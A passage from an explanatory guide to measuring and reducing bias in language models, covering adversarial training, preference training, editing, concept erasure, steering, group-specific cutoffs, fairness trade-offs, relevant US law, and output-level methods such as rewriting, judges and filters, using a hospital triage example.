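4. adjust the main model to predict urgency well while making the adversary's predictions worse, and repeat from the first step.

In step 4, the main model's training tries to minimise

loss = urgency error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up. With λ at 0.5, suppose a change in the weights raises the urgency error from 0.30 to 0.32 and the adversary's error from 0.40 to 0.60. The loss falls from 0.10 to 0.02, so training will favour the change.

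An adversary's failure shows only that this particular classifier could no longer find the patient's sex. For this reason, developers sometimes train against several adversaries at once, but this may not help much. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021), a new classifier could still recover the protected attribute from the main model's activations about 84% of the time when that model had been trained against one adversary, and 85% when it had been trained against several.

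### Preference training on paired answers

Suppliers use preference training to make assistants more helpful, but a developer can also use it to target a bias. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) did this for gender in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, using questions from BBQ. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. The better answer is "Not answerable" and the worse one is "The female teacher".

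They used direct preference optimisation, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new / old probability of the better answer) − log(new / old probability of the worse answer)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly training ties the model to the original. If the better answer's probability rises from 20% to 40% and the worse answer's falls from 40% to 20%, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.626, and further training lowers it more.

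The researchers trained three models on 7,694 such pairs and then tested them on nine kinds of bias. Accuracy rose on most of the tests, including the held-out gender questions. Questions about physical appearance were an exception:

| BBQ questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ambiguous | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Appearance, ambiguous | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |
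| Appearance, answer given in the text | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

After training, the models more often picked a person when the text gave no grounds for it. Overall accuracy on the appearance questions would have hidden this, because it rose in every model. Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.6 points) and disability (by 4.0 points).

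Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover, but they measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the extra wrong answers followed stereotypes or came from the models guessing more often. The small drop for Qwen also deserves some caution, since one of the p-values published for that model is 1.611, and a p-value can't exceed 1. Because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, the gains on gender may not carry over to other tasks.

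Pairs like these would help little with triage, where the model has to rate every letter. The hospital could instead pair the correct urgency rating for a woman's letter with the lower rating the model tends to give.

### Editing and pruning

Preference training can change weights throughout a model. Editing aims to change only the components that carry a bias, so the editor first has to find them. One way is causal tracing, which *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* applies to pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The researcher:

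1. runs both sentences and records how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped one;
2. adds random noise to the model's representation of "Italy", which weakens the preference;
3. puts back the original activation at one point in the model, leaves the noise everywhere else, and measures how much of the preference returns.

The result for each point is

share restored = (preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (original preference − preference with noise)

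Suppose the original preference was 0.4, noise cut it to 0.1, and restoring one layer's activation raised it to 0.25. That restored 0.15 of the 0.3 lost, or half, so the layer would be a good candidate for editing.

BiasEdit, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains small editor networks to calculate changes to the model's weights. Training rewards changes that make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally probable, and penalises those that alter the model's predictions for unrelated sentences.

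Pruning is a cruder method, in which the developer switches off a component, such as a group of artificial neurons, by setting its weights to zero. This takes little work, but a component that contributes to a stereotype may also help the model with grammar or medical facts, and pruning removes those contributions too. Causal tracing doesn't rule out this overlap, because it measures only the component's contribution to one preference.

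An edit can also be too narrow. In one case, edits changed the year a model stated but not the year its verb tenses implied.

### Subtracting a direction

Linear erasure treats a layer's activations for a text as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in space. If letters about men and letters about women tend to lie in different places, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a direction for sex. Erasure removes each letter's position along that direction.

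Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the vectors for letters about men average (8, 6) and those for letters about women average (4, 3).

1. The difference between the averages is (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6).
2. A woman's letter at (3, 1) lies 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3 units along that direction.
3. Subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8) moves the letter to (0.6, −0.8).

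The same subtraction moves both groups' averages to (0, 0), so the averages no longer differ. It also removes anything else the direction encoded.

A single subtraction along a badly chosen direction leaves other clues to sex. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. This can take dozens of rounds, and each discards information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single subtraction along the difference between the averages. The single subtraction hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well and changed the vectors less. INLP did better on some measures of bias, but adding random projections to the single subtraction gave similar results, so the later rounds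 were probably not finding subtler traces of gender.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step can be enough. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If men and women have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives both groups the same average score, and training can't find one that does better than assigning every letter the same probability. The paper proves that the reverse is also true. Its method of the same name makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible:

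new vector = x − W⁻¹PW(x − average of all vectors)

Here W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the groups, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The method uses only averages and correlations from labelled data, so it requires no repeated training.

The researchers used LEACE to erase information about sex from BERT's vectors for online biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, and the gap rose to 15.8 points. A hospital that fine-tunes a classifier after erasing sex from its inputs could bring back much of the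 bias in the same way.

### When the attribute is related to the outcome

Men's and women's activations can have equal averages across all letters and still differ among the emergencies. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for emergencies and another is 1 for male patients, with both 0 otherwise, and that 80% of the men's letters and 20% of the women's concern emergencies. The men's average is then (0.8, 1) and the women's is (0.2, 0), a difference of (0.6, 1). Erasing that direction leaves only the emergency coordinate minus 0.6 times the male one. This value averages 0.2 for both groups across all letters, but among emergencies it is 0.4 for men and 1 for women.

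| Letter | Emergency coordinate | Male coordinate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, emergency | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Man, no emergency | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Woman, emergency | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Woman, no emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Men and women now have the same average score, 0.2, so the erasure has met its goal. But anyone who knows that a letter concerns an emergency can still tell the patient's sex, because women's emergencies score 1.0 and men's score 0.4. The erasure has also made triage harder. Emergencies and other cases used to differ by 1, but a man's emergency now scores only 0.4 above a woman's minor complaint, and real letters vary enough that many of these scores overlap.

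He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the attribute and the outcome are related, any erasure that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both across all cases and within each outcome must also destroy the linear signal for the outcome. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the outcome was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After they applied LEACE, a classifier could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

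Their alternative removes only the differences within each outcome. In the example, this deletes the male coordinate and leaves the emergency coordinate intact. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, chest tubes were about as hard to detect as with LEACE. The method needs data labelled with both the attribute and the outcome, and someone can still guess the attribute from the outcome. He and colleagues used images, but the proof applies to any vectors.

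For triage, removing only the differences within each outcome is the better choice, provided the urgency labels are accurate. If doctors have missed heart attacks in women, the method will treat those cases as non-emergencies and preserve the mistake.

### Steering a model's hiring decisions

Steering changes a generative model's activations while it runs. A developer can add a direction to push the model towards a concept, subtract that direction completely, or move every text to the same fixed position along it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that complete subtraction is a special case of LEACE, in which the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

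Karvonen and Marks applied affine concept editing, the fixed-position method, to the hiring decisions that anti-bias instructions had failed to correct. When the prompts described a real employer, gaps in interview rates had reached up to 12 percentage points, and the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the applicant's race or sex changed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

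To edit a model, they:

1. ran it on invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differed in the race or sex of the person described, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer;
2. took the difference between the averages, divided each coordinate by its usual variation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u;
3. found the midpoint b between the two groups' positions along u;
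4. changed the activations at every layer and every token while the model read real résumés.

For one attribute, the change in step 4 is

new activation = old activation − (position along u − b) × u

In the two-dimensional example, letters about men average 10 units along the direction and letters about women average 5, so the midpoint is 7.5. The woman's letter at (3, 1) is 3 units along the direction. Editing moves it up to 7.5 units, which puts it at (6.6, 3.7), whereas complete subtraction moved it to (0.6, −0.8). The edited letter stays closer to the model's usual values, which matters in practice because complete subtraction left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

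Affine editing reduced the gaps in all four open models to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in every case. It also worked when the résumés were anonymous and only a college affiliation suggested the applicant's race, although the researchers had calculated the directions from different texts. General ability, measured by a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge (MMLU), fell by these amounts:

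| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

This is the best evidence so far that a buyer can correct an inherited bias without retraining, and there was little downside for three of the four models. But it covers only Black and white applicants and two sexes. The real résumés were all for information technology, and most prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. In the settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edited models were about as selective as before, but this doesn't show whether they chose equally good candidates. The researchers couldn't edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because they didn't have the weights.

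### What remains after erasure

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that erasure mostly hides bias. The paper studied older systems that gave each word one fixed vector. A popular debiasing method removed the "she"-to-"he" direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, so "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which are also stereotyped as female, because the method had barely changed the distances between neutral words.

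To measure the remaining gender bias, they took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, leaving out explicitly gendered words such as "mother". When a program sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels, the clusters matched the original associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing. The classifier was more accurate on vectors from another method, which applied debiasing during training.

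The later methods INLP and LEACE partly address this problem. They use labelled data to find the attribute instead of relying on pairs such as "he" and "she", so they should leave fewer traces of it. But Gonen and Goldberg used a nonlinear classifier, and LEACE's guarantee covers only linear ones. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

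A model may contain information about sex without using it to make decisions. *Diverse Adversaries* offers some support for this. A classifier could recover the protected attribute from the activations 67% of the time after INLP, compared with 84–85% after adversarial training. Yet the adversarially trained models were more accurate overall and treated the groups more evenly. The rates at which they correctly recognised positive cases differed between the two groups by 12 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 for INLP. The hiring experiment also fits this explanation, because editing evened out the decisions whether or not a classifier could still have found the applicant's race.

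This reply holds only if the rest of the system stays the same. *LEACE* retrained a classifier, which quickly regained most of the old gap. The hospital can judge the edit by the model's decisions if it will use the edited model as it is, but if it plans to train the model further or share the activations with others, whatever a classifier can recover is a real risk.

Hiding an attribute may also make a model more biased. Paraschou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that a post-trained version of Llama 3 70B often failed to represent race in its early layers when the context was ambiguous. The model that represented race less was more biased in those cases, probably because this failure kept its safety training from taking effect.

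### Comparisons and side effects

An influential 2022 study by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy compared debiasing methods on BERT, GPT-2 and similar models. The methods worked less reliably for race and religion than for gender. Better scores on bias benchmarks often came with worse language modelling, which made the scores hard to interpret. A model so damaged that it chose between sentences at random would score 50% on StereoSet, the same as an unbiased one.

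In their 2026 study of small models, Trhlik and colleagues found some of the same problems. They applied INLP and Sent-Debias, which subtracts several directions estimated from sentences, to BERT and two smaller models. Sent-Debias reduced gender bias in all three. INLP reduced the overall bias score when aimed at gender but not when aimed at race, where it also made the models less accurate. Among the methods that retrained the models, a loss function designed to neutralise stereotypes about pronouns reduced both bias and performance the most. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, had a weaker effect on bias.

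For newer generative models, the broadest comparison is by Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* They took ten models with up to 7 billion parameters and tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time. After each attempt, they measured all four on StereoSet with a score that combines bias and coherence:

combined score = coherence × min(bias score, 100 − bias score) / 50

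Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one. A model with a coherence of 90 and a bias score of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40 / 50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the bias score to 55 but also lowers coherence to 75, the combined score drops to 67.5 because the loss of coherence outweighs the reduction in bias.

| Method | Runs in which the targeted bias score fell |
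|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Subtracting a direction in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Subtracting a direction in one layer | 35.0% |

A method with no effect would lower the score about half the time by chance, and only BiasEdit did clearly better than that. Its lead is partly due to the researchers training its editor networks on StereoSet examples. Its results also varied by far the most.

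The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5%. A lower combined score can reflect a loss of coherence rather than an increase in bias. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average, and small models tended to suffer most. The religion results rest on only 78 examples. Still, reductions in one stereotype frequently came with increases in others, which Chand and colleagues attribute to concepts that overlap in the model because they appear together in its training text.

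Subtracting a direction did much worse here than editing did in the hiring experiment. The models here were smaller, and the two papers measured different things, but the technique may also explain part of the difference. Chand and colleagues calculated one direction from a model's final layer and removed it from earlier layers, where the model may represent the concept differently. Karvonen and Marks calculated a separate direction for each layer and moved activations to a midpoint. But they checked only race and sex, so their results don't show whether the edits made the models less fair to older or disabled applicants.

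A hospital that edits an open model for hiring should therefore also test attributes it did not target. As with fine-tuning, it needs a control, and *LEACE* provides an example. Erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. If erasing random directions narrowed the gap between men and women in the hospital's model as much as erasing the direction for sex did, the improvement would have little to do with sex.

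## Removing bias from outputs

A buyer that can't edit a model's weights or steer its activations can still decide how to use its outputs. If the model produces scores, the buyer can move the cutoff that turns them into decisions. If the model generates text, the buyer can choose between drafts, rewrite them or hold them back. Most of these methods work even when the supplier keeps the model on its own servers.

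### A separate cutoff for each group

Suppose the hospital's model scores every referral letter from 0 to 100, and staff treat letters above 50 as urgent. The hospital compares the scores of 1,000 letters about men and 1,000 about women with what the patients turned out to have. The figures are invented.

| | Men, cutoff 50 | Women, cutoff 50 | Women, cutoff 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies rated urgent | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
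| Other letters rated urgent | 80 of 800 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Share of urgent ratings that are right | 67% | 57% | 47% |

With a single cutoff for both sexes, the true-positive rate (the share of emergencies that the model catches) is 80% for men and 60% for women. Lowering the women's cutoff to 38 makes the rates equal. The model then catches 20 more emergencies but produces 45 more false positives, a little over two for each additional emergency caught. This is worthwhile if a false positive takes five minutes of a doctor's time, but less so if it delays another patient's treatment.

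*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls equal true-positive rates "equal opportunity". The stricter standard, "equalized odds", also requires equal false-positive rates. The new cutoff happens to meet both standards, but often no pair of fixed cutoffs will. The system then has to assign ratings at random for some scores, so two women with identical scores could get different ratings, and a hospital would struggle to defend that difference.

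To set the cutoffs, the hospital needs past scores, the true outcomes and each patient's group. For a new letter it needs only the score and the group. The outcomes must be reliable and the sample large enough. With only 100 emergencies among the women, the 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### What equal rates cost

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much of the maximum profit a hypothetical lender would keep under different lending rules. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3%, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2%, and equal approval rates 69.8%. Equalized odds reduces profit because the lender must judge every group as poorly as the one for which the scores are least informative.

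*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested separate cutoffs for each group on ordinary classifiers, not language models, in eight evaluations that included lending, health and education. When the aim was equal rates of positive decisions, the gap between groups narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 percentage points. It widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been under 5 points, though the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in one test set, caused most of the failures with large gaps. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed.

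The loss of accuracy varied widely. On one set of law-school data, two models lost about 15 points and a third lost 1 point, though all three reduced the gap by nearly the same amount.

An equal ratio can also hide a bad result. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With the new cutoffs, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, which brought the ratio close to 1 but was twice the true rate. Part of the increase in predicted defaults may have come from the software, which also changed the measure of accuracy it maximised.

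### When the group is unknown

Group cutoffs don't work if the hospital has no record of the group. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, instead have the language model estimate probabilities for both the outcome and the person's group. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then turns those probabilities into decisions that treat the groups more evenly.

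The method worked with GPT-4o through an interface that returned the probabilities of the possible answers. On one income dataset, it did better with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples than classifiers trained on the raw data or on the model's internal representations. With more examples, those classifiers overtook it. The software also guesses people's race, which a hospital might not want to explain to job applicants.

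### Why fairness criteria conflict

In the hospital's table, equal error rates come with unequal reliability. After the change, an urgent rating is right 67% of the time for men but only 47% of the time for women. A formula that Chouldechova published in 2017 explains why:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true-positive rate

Here p is the share of letters that concern emergencies (the base rate), and precision is the share of urgent ratings that are right. For men, the false-positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. For women to have the same precision and true-positive rate, their false-positive rate would have to be 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4%. Precision, true-positive rate and false-positive rate can all match between the two groups only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

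Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the letters that score 70 concern emergencies, and likewise for other scores. With the same two exceptions, a calibrated score can't also give both groups the same average among emergencies and the same average among other letters. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), equal rates of positive decisions conflict with both calibration and equal error rates.

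These proofs concern exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting the conflicting criteria at once. Coming close may be good enough when base rates are similar, but a difference between 67% and 47% is too large to ignore.

The hospital therefore has to choose a fairness criterion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. If a doctor rereads every letter marked urgent, triage is closest to the screening test, and the lower cutoff for women is reasonable.

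### The law on correcting by group

The same correction could be illegal in hiring. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A US hospital that scored nursing job applications would probably break this rule if it set a lower cutoff for one group. The rule doesn't cover triage, although other discrimination laws may.

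Leaving a gap uncorrected is also risky. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended that effect. The Justice Department now wants to narrow this doctrine. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its Office of Legal Counsel argues that federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race.

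Its main example is a fire department in New Haven that discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the department in 2009 because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The opinion goes further and treats even a neutral change as discrimination if the aim is to alter the racial balance. On that view, lowering the cutoff for everyone could be unlawful if the hospital did it for that reason.

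According to *Disparate impact liability*, a note by the law firm Constangy, courts generally still apply the existing disparate impact standard rather than the department's narrower reading, and one court allowed such claims over Workday's applicant-screening software to proceed. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) warns that the Supreme Court's "colorblind" reading of the Constitution could eventually threaten even voluntary corrections, such as choosing the model with the smaller racial gap. A US employer should get legal advice before correcting a gap, and should record its reasons.

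### Changing word probabilities

When a model writes a summary, cutoffs don't help, but software can adjust the probabilities of the possible next words before the model chooses one.

Self-debiasing uses what a model has learned about stereotypes to reduce bias in its output. The software runs the text through the model twice, once unchanged and once after a line stating that what follows is sexist. If this line makes a word more probable, the software multiplies the word's probability in the unchanged text by e^(−λ × increase), where λ sets the strength of the correction.

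Suppose the text is "The surgeon washed", and the model gives "his" a probability of 60% and "her" 20%. The added line raises "his" to 80% and makes all other words less likely. With λ at 5, the software multiplies 60% by e^(−1), or 0.37, which gives 22%. Rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100% then gives "his" 36% and "her" 32%.

A method called DExperts contrasts two additional models instead. One has learned from harmless text and the other from deliberately toxic text:

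new probability ∝ ordinary probability × (harmless model's probability / toxic model's probability)^α

Suppose the harmless model gives "his" and "her" probabilities of 40% each, while the toxic one gives them 80% and 10%. With α at 0.5, the original three-to-one preference for "his" almost disappears. Neither method checks the facts, though, so either can weaken the preference for "his" even when the letter says that the surgeon is a man.

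Both methods need the word probabilities at every step, which rules out many commercial interfaces. They also need more computing power. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that contrasting two models requires running both, though this adds no extra run if the buyer already uses the smaller model to speed up the larger one. A newer method, *COFT* (2026), also leaves the weights unchanged but sets aside 10–15% of each dataset for calibration, so the buyer needs representative examples as well.

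### Choosing among drafts and rewriting

Other methods need only the model's text. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, compared three of them on 100 English sentences, each missing a word and written to invite stereotypes. In the first method, the model proposed eight words and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, picked the best. In critique and revision, the judge explained what was wrong with the model's word and the model tried again, up to five times. In self-audit, the model checked its own word against eight written principles. The judge then scored the results from 0 (biased) to 1 (fair).

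| Model | No correction | Best of eight | Critique and revision | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Choosing among drafts failed for the small models because the eight words they suggested were nearly identical. Critique and revision did best, but the test heavily favours it because the same judge wrote the critiques and gave the final score, and the software kept a revision only if that judge rated it higher overall. No people checked the scores.

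The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 words freely. Critique and revision raised its score from 0.46 to about 0.65, with 1.08 model calls and 1.15 judge calls per word. Self-audit reached about the same score with 2.65 model calls and 1.40 judge calls per word. The small models' writing often became incoherent, so Raheem suggests revising whole sentences or paragraphs instead.

One of these texts described nurses looking to a new lead surgeon. The judge scored "him" 0.3 and "her" 1.0. A single "her" is harmless, but a system that always wrote "her" would have replaced one skew with another, which a judge that sees one text at a time can't detect. Raheem says the approach treats the problem without fixing its cause.

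The greater danger for the hospital is that a rewriting model might delete a fact, such as a patient's sex or age, to make a summary sound neutral. Staff should compare a sample of rewritten summaries with the letters.

### Bias in the judge

A judge model also has inherited biases. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared open models' ratings with those of human annotators. The ratings of all the base models and most of the post-trained ones matched those of White annotators more closely than those of Black or Asian annotators. On the paper's measure of agreement, the average gap between agreement with White annotators and agreement with Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for post-trained models. The gaps are partly due to unequal numbers of annotators, since they shrank when the researchers equalized the numbers across groups.

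Suppliers use reward models as judges in post-training, and training these models on human preferences doesn't necessarily remove the biases they inherited from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how reward models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama tended to favour words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships. The difference appeared even when both were trained on the same preferences. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to largely remove it, and with that much data a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both.

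A stronger judge does not fully solve the problem either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that irrelevant features of an answer still influenced strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

The hospital can run a paired-prompt test on the judge, using summaries instead of letters. A judge from a different model family may share fewer of the writing model's blind spots. Doctors should score some of the summaries themselves.

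### Blocking filters

A filter checks a finished answer and withholds it if it looks biased. It needs only the text and usually one extra check per answer, but false alarms can be frequent. Raheem asked each model whether its next word could reinforce a stereotype, intending to run the full correction only on a "yes". Qwen flagged 6.5% of its words, GPT-4o-mini 13% and Gemma 95.5%.

A filter can also shift the balance of the answers that remain. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about a disputed policy: 40 in favour, 40 against and 20 neutral. A filter for harsh language blocks 4 of the answers in favour and 20 of those against. The share in favour rises from 40% to 47%, and the share against falls to 26%, although the model hasn't changed.

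### Does filtering add bias and leave the old one in place?

Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, argue that this happened at OpenAI. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete sentences such as "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each language, and people labelled the answers. They expected Polish answers to be more conservative than Swedish ones, and Spanish answers to be more hostile to Catalan independence than Catalan ones, matching public opinion where each language is spoken.

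| Answers counted | Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on abortion | Polish | 43% | 57% |
| Liberal on abortion | Swedish | 53% | 67% |
| Liberal on abortion | English | 49% | 96% |
| Against Catalan independence | Catalan | 31% | 9% |
| Against Catalan independence | Spanish | 61% | 39% |

The gap between Swedish and Polish stayed at about 10 points, and the gap between Spanish and Catalan at about 30. Walker and Timoneda conclude that the bias from the training data remained and that OpenAI's filters added a liberal bias. They recommend curated training data instead of later corrections.

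Later evidence supports the claim that old biases survive. Christian and colleagues' judges kept much of the bias they had inherited, and Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes learned early in pretraining mostly persisted through post-training. But Liu and colleagues restored balance to one-sided models by training them further on a mixture of answers.

The claim about filters is much weaker. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in size, training data and post-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a filter. The study also labelled answers about Catalonia only as "against" or "not against" independence, so a shift towards neutral answers would look like a new bias in favour of it. Walker and Timoneda themselves describe GPT-4's answers as more moderate.

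There is better evidence that post-training can add a skew. Bladon and Bent found that it gave one Qwen model a strong preference for China. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, base models generally agreed most with the oldest annotators, while most post-trained models agreed most with the youngest. The racial gap in agreement kept its direction after post-training but was about half as large. These results don't cover filters.

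The evidence also does not support relying on curated pretraining data alone, since Yahia and colleagues' 25 data recipes had unpredictable effects on bias. To test its own filter, the hospital can save the model's answers before and after filtering, then compare how often the filter blocks answers about each group and how the balance of views changes.
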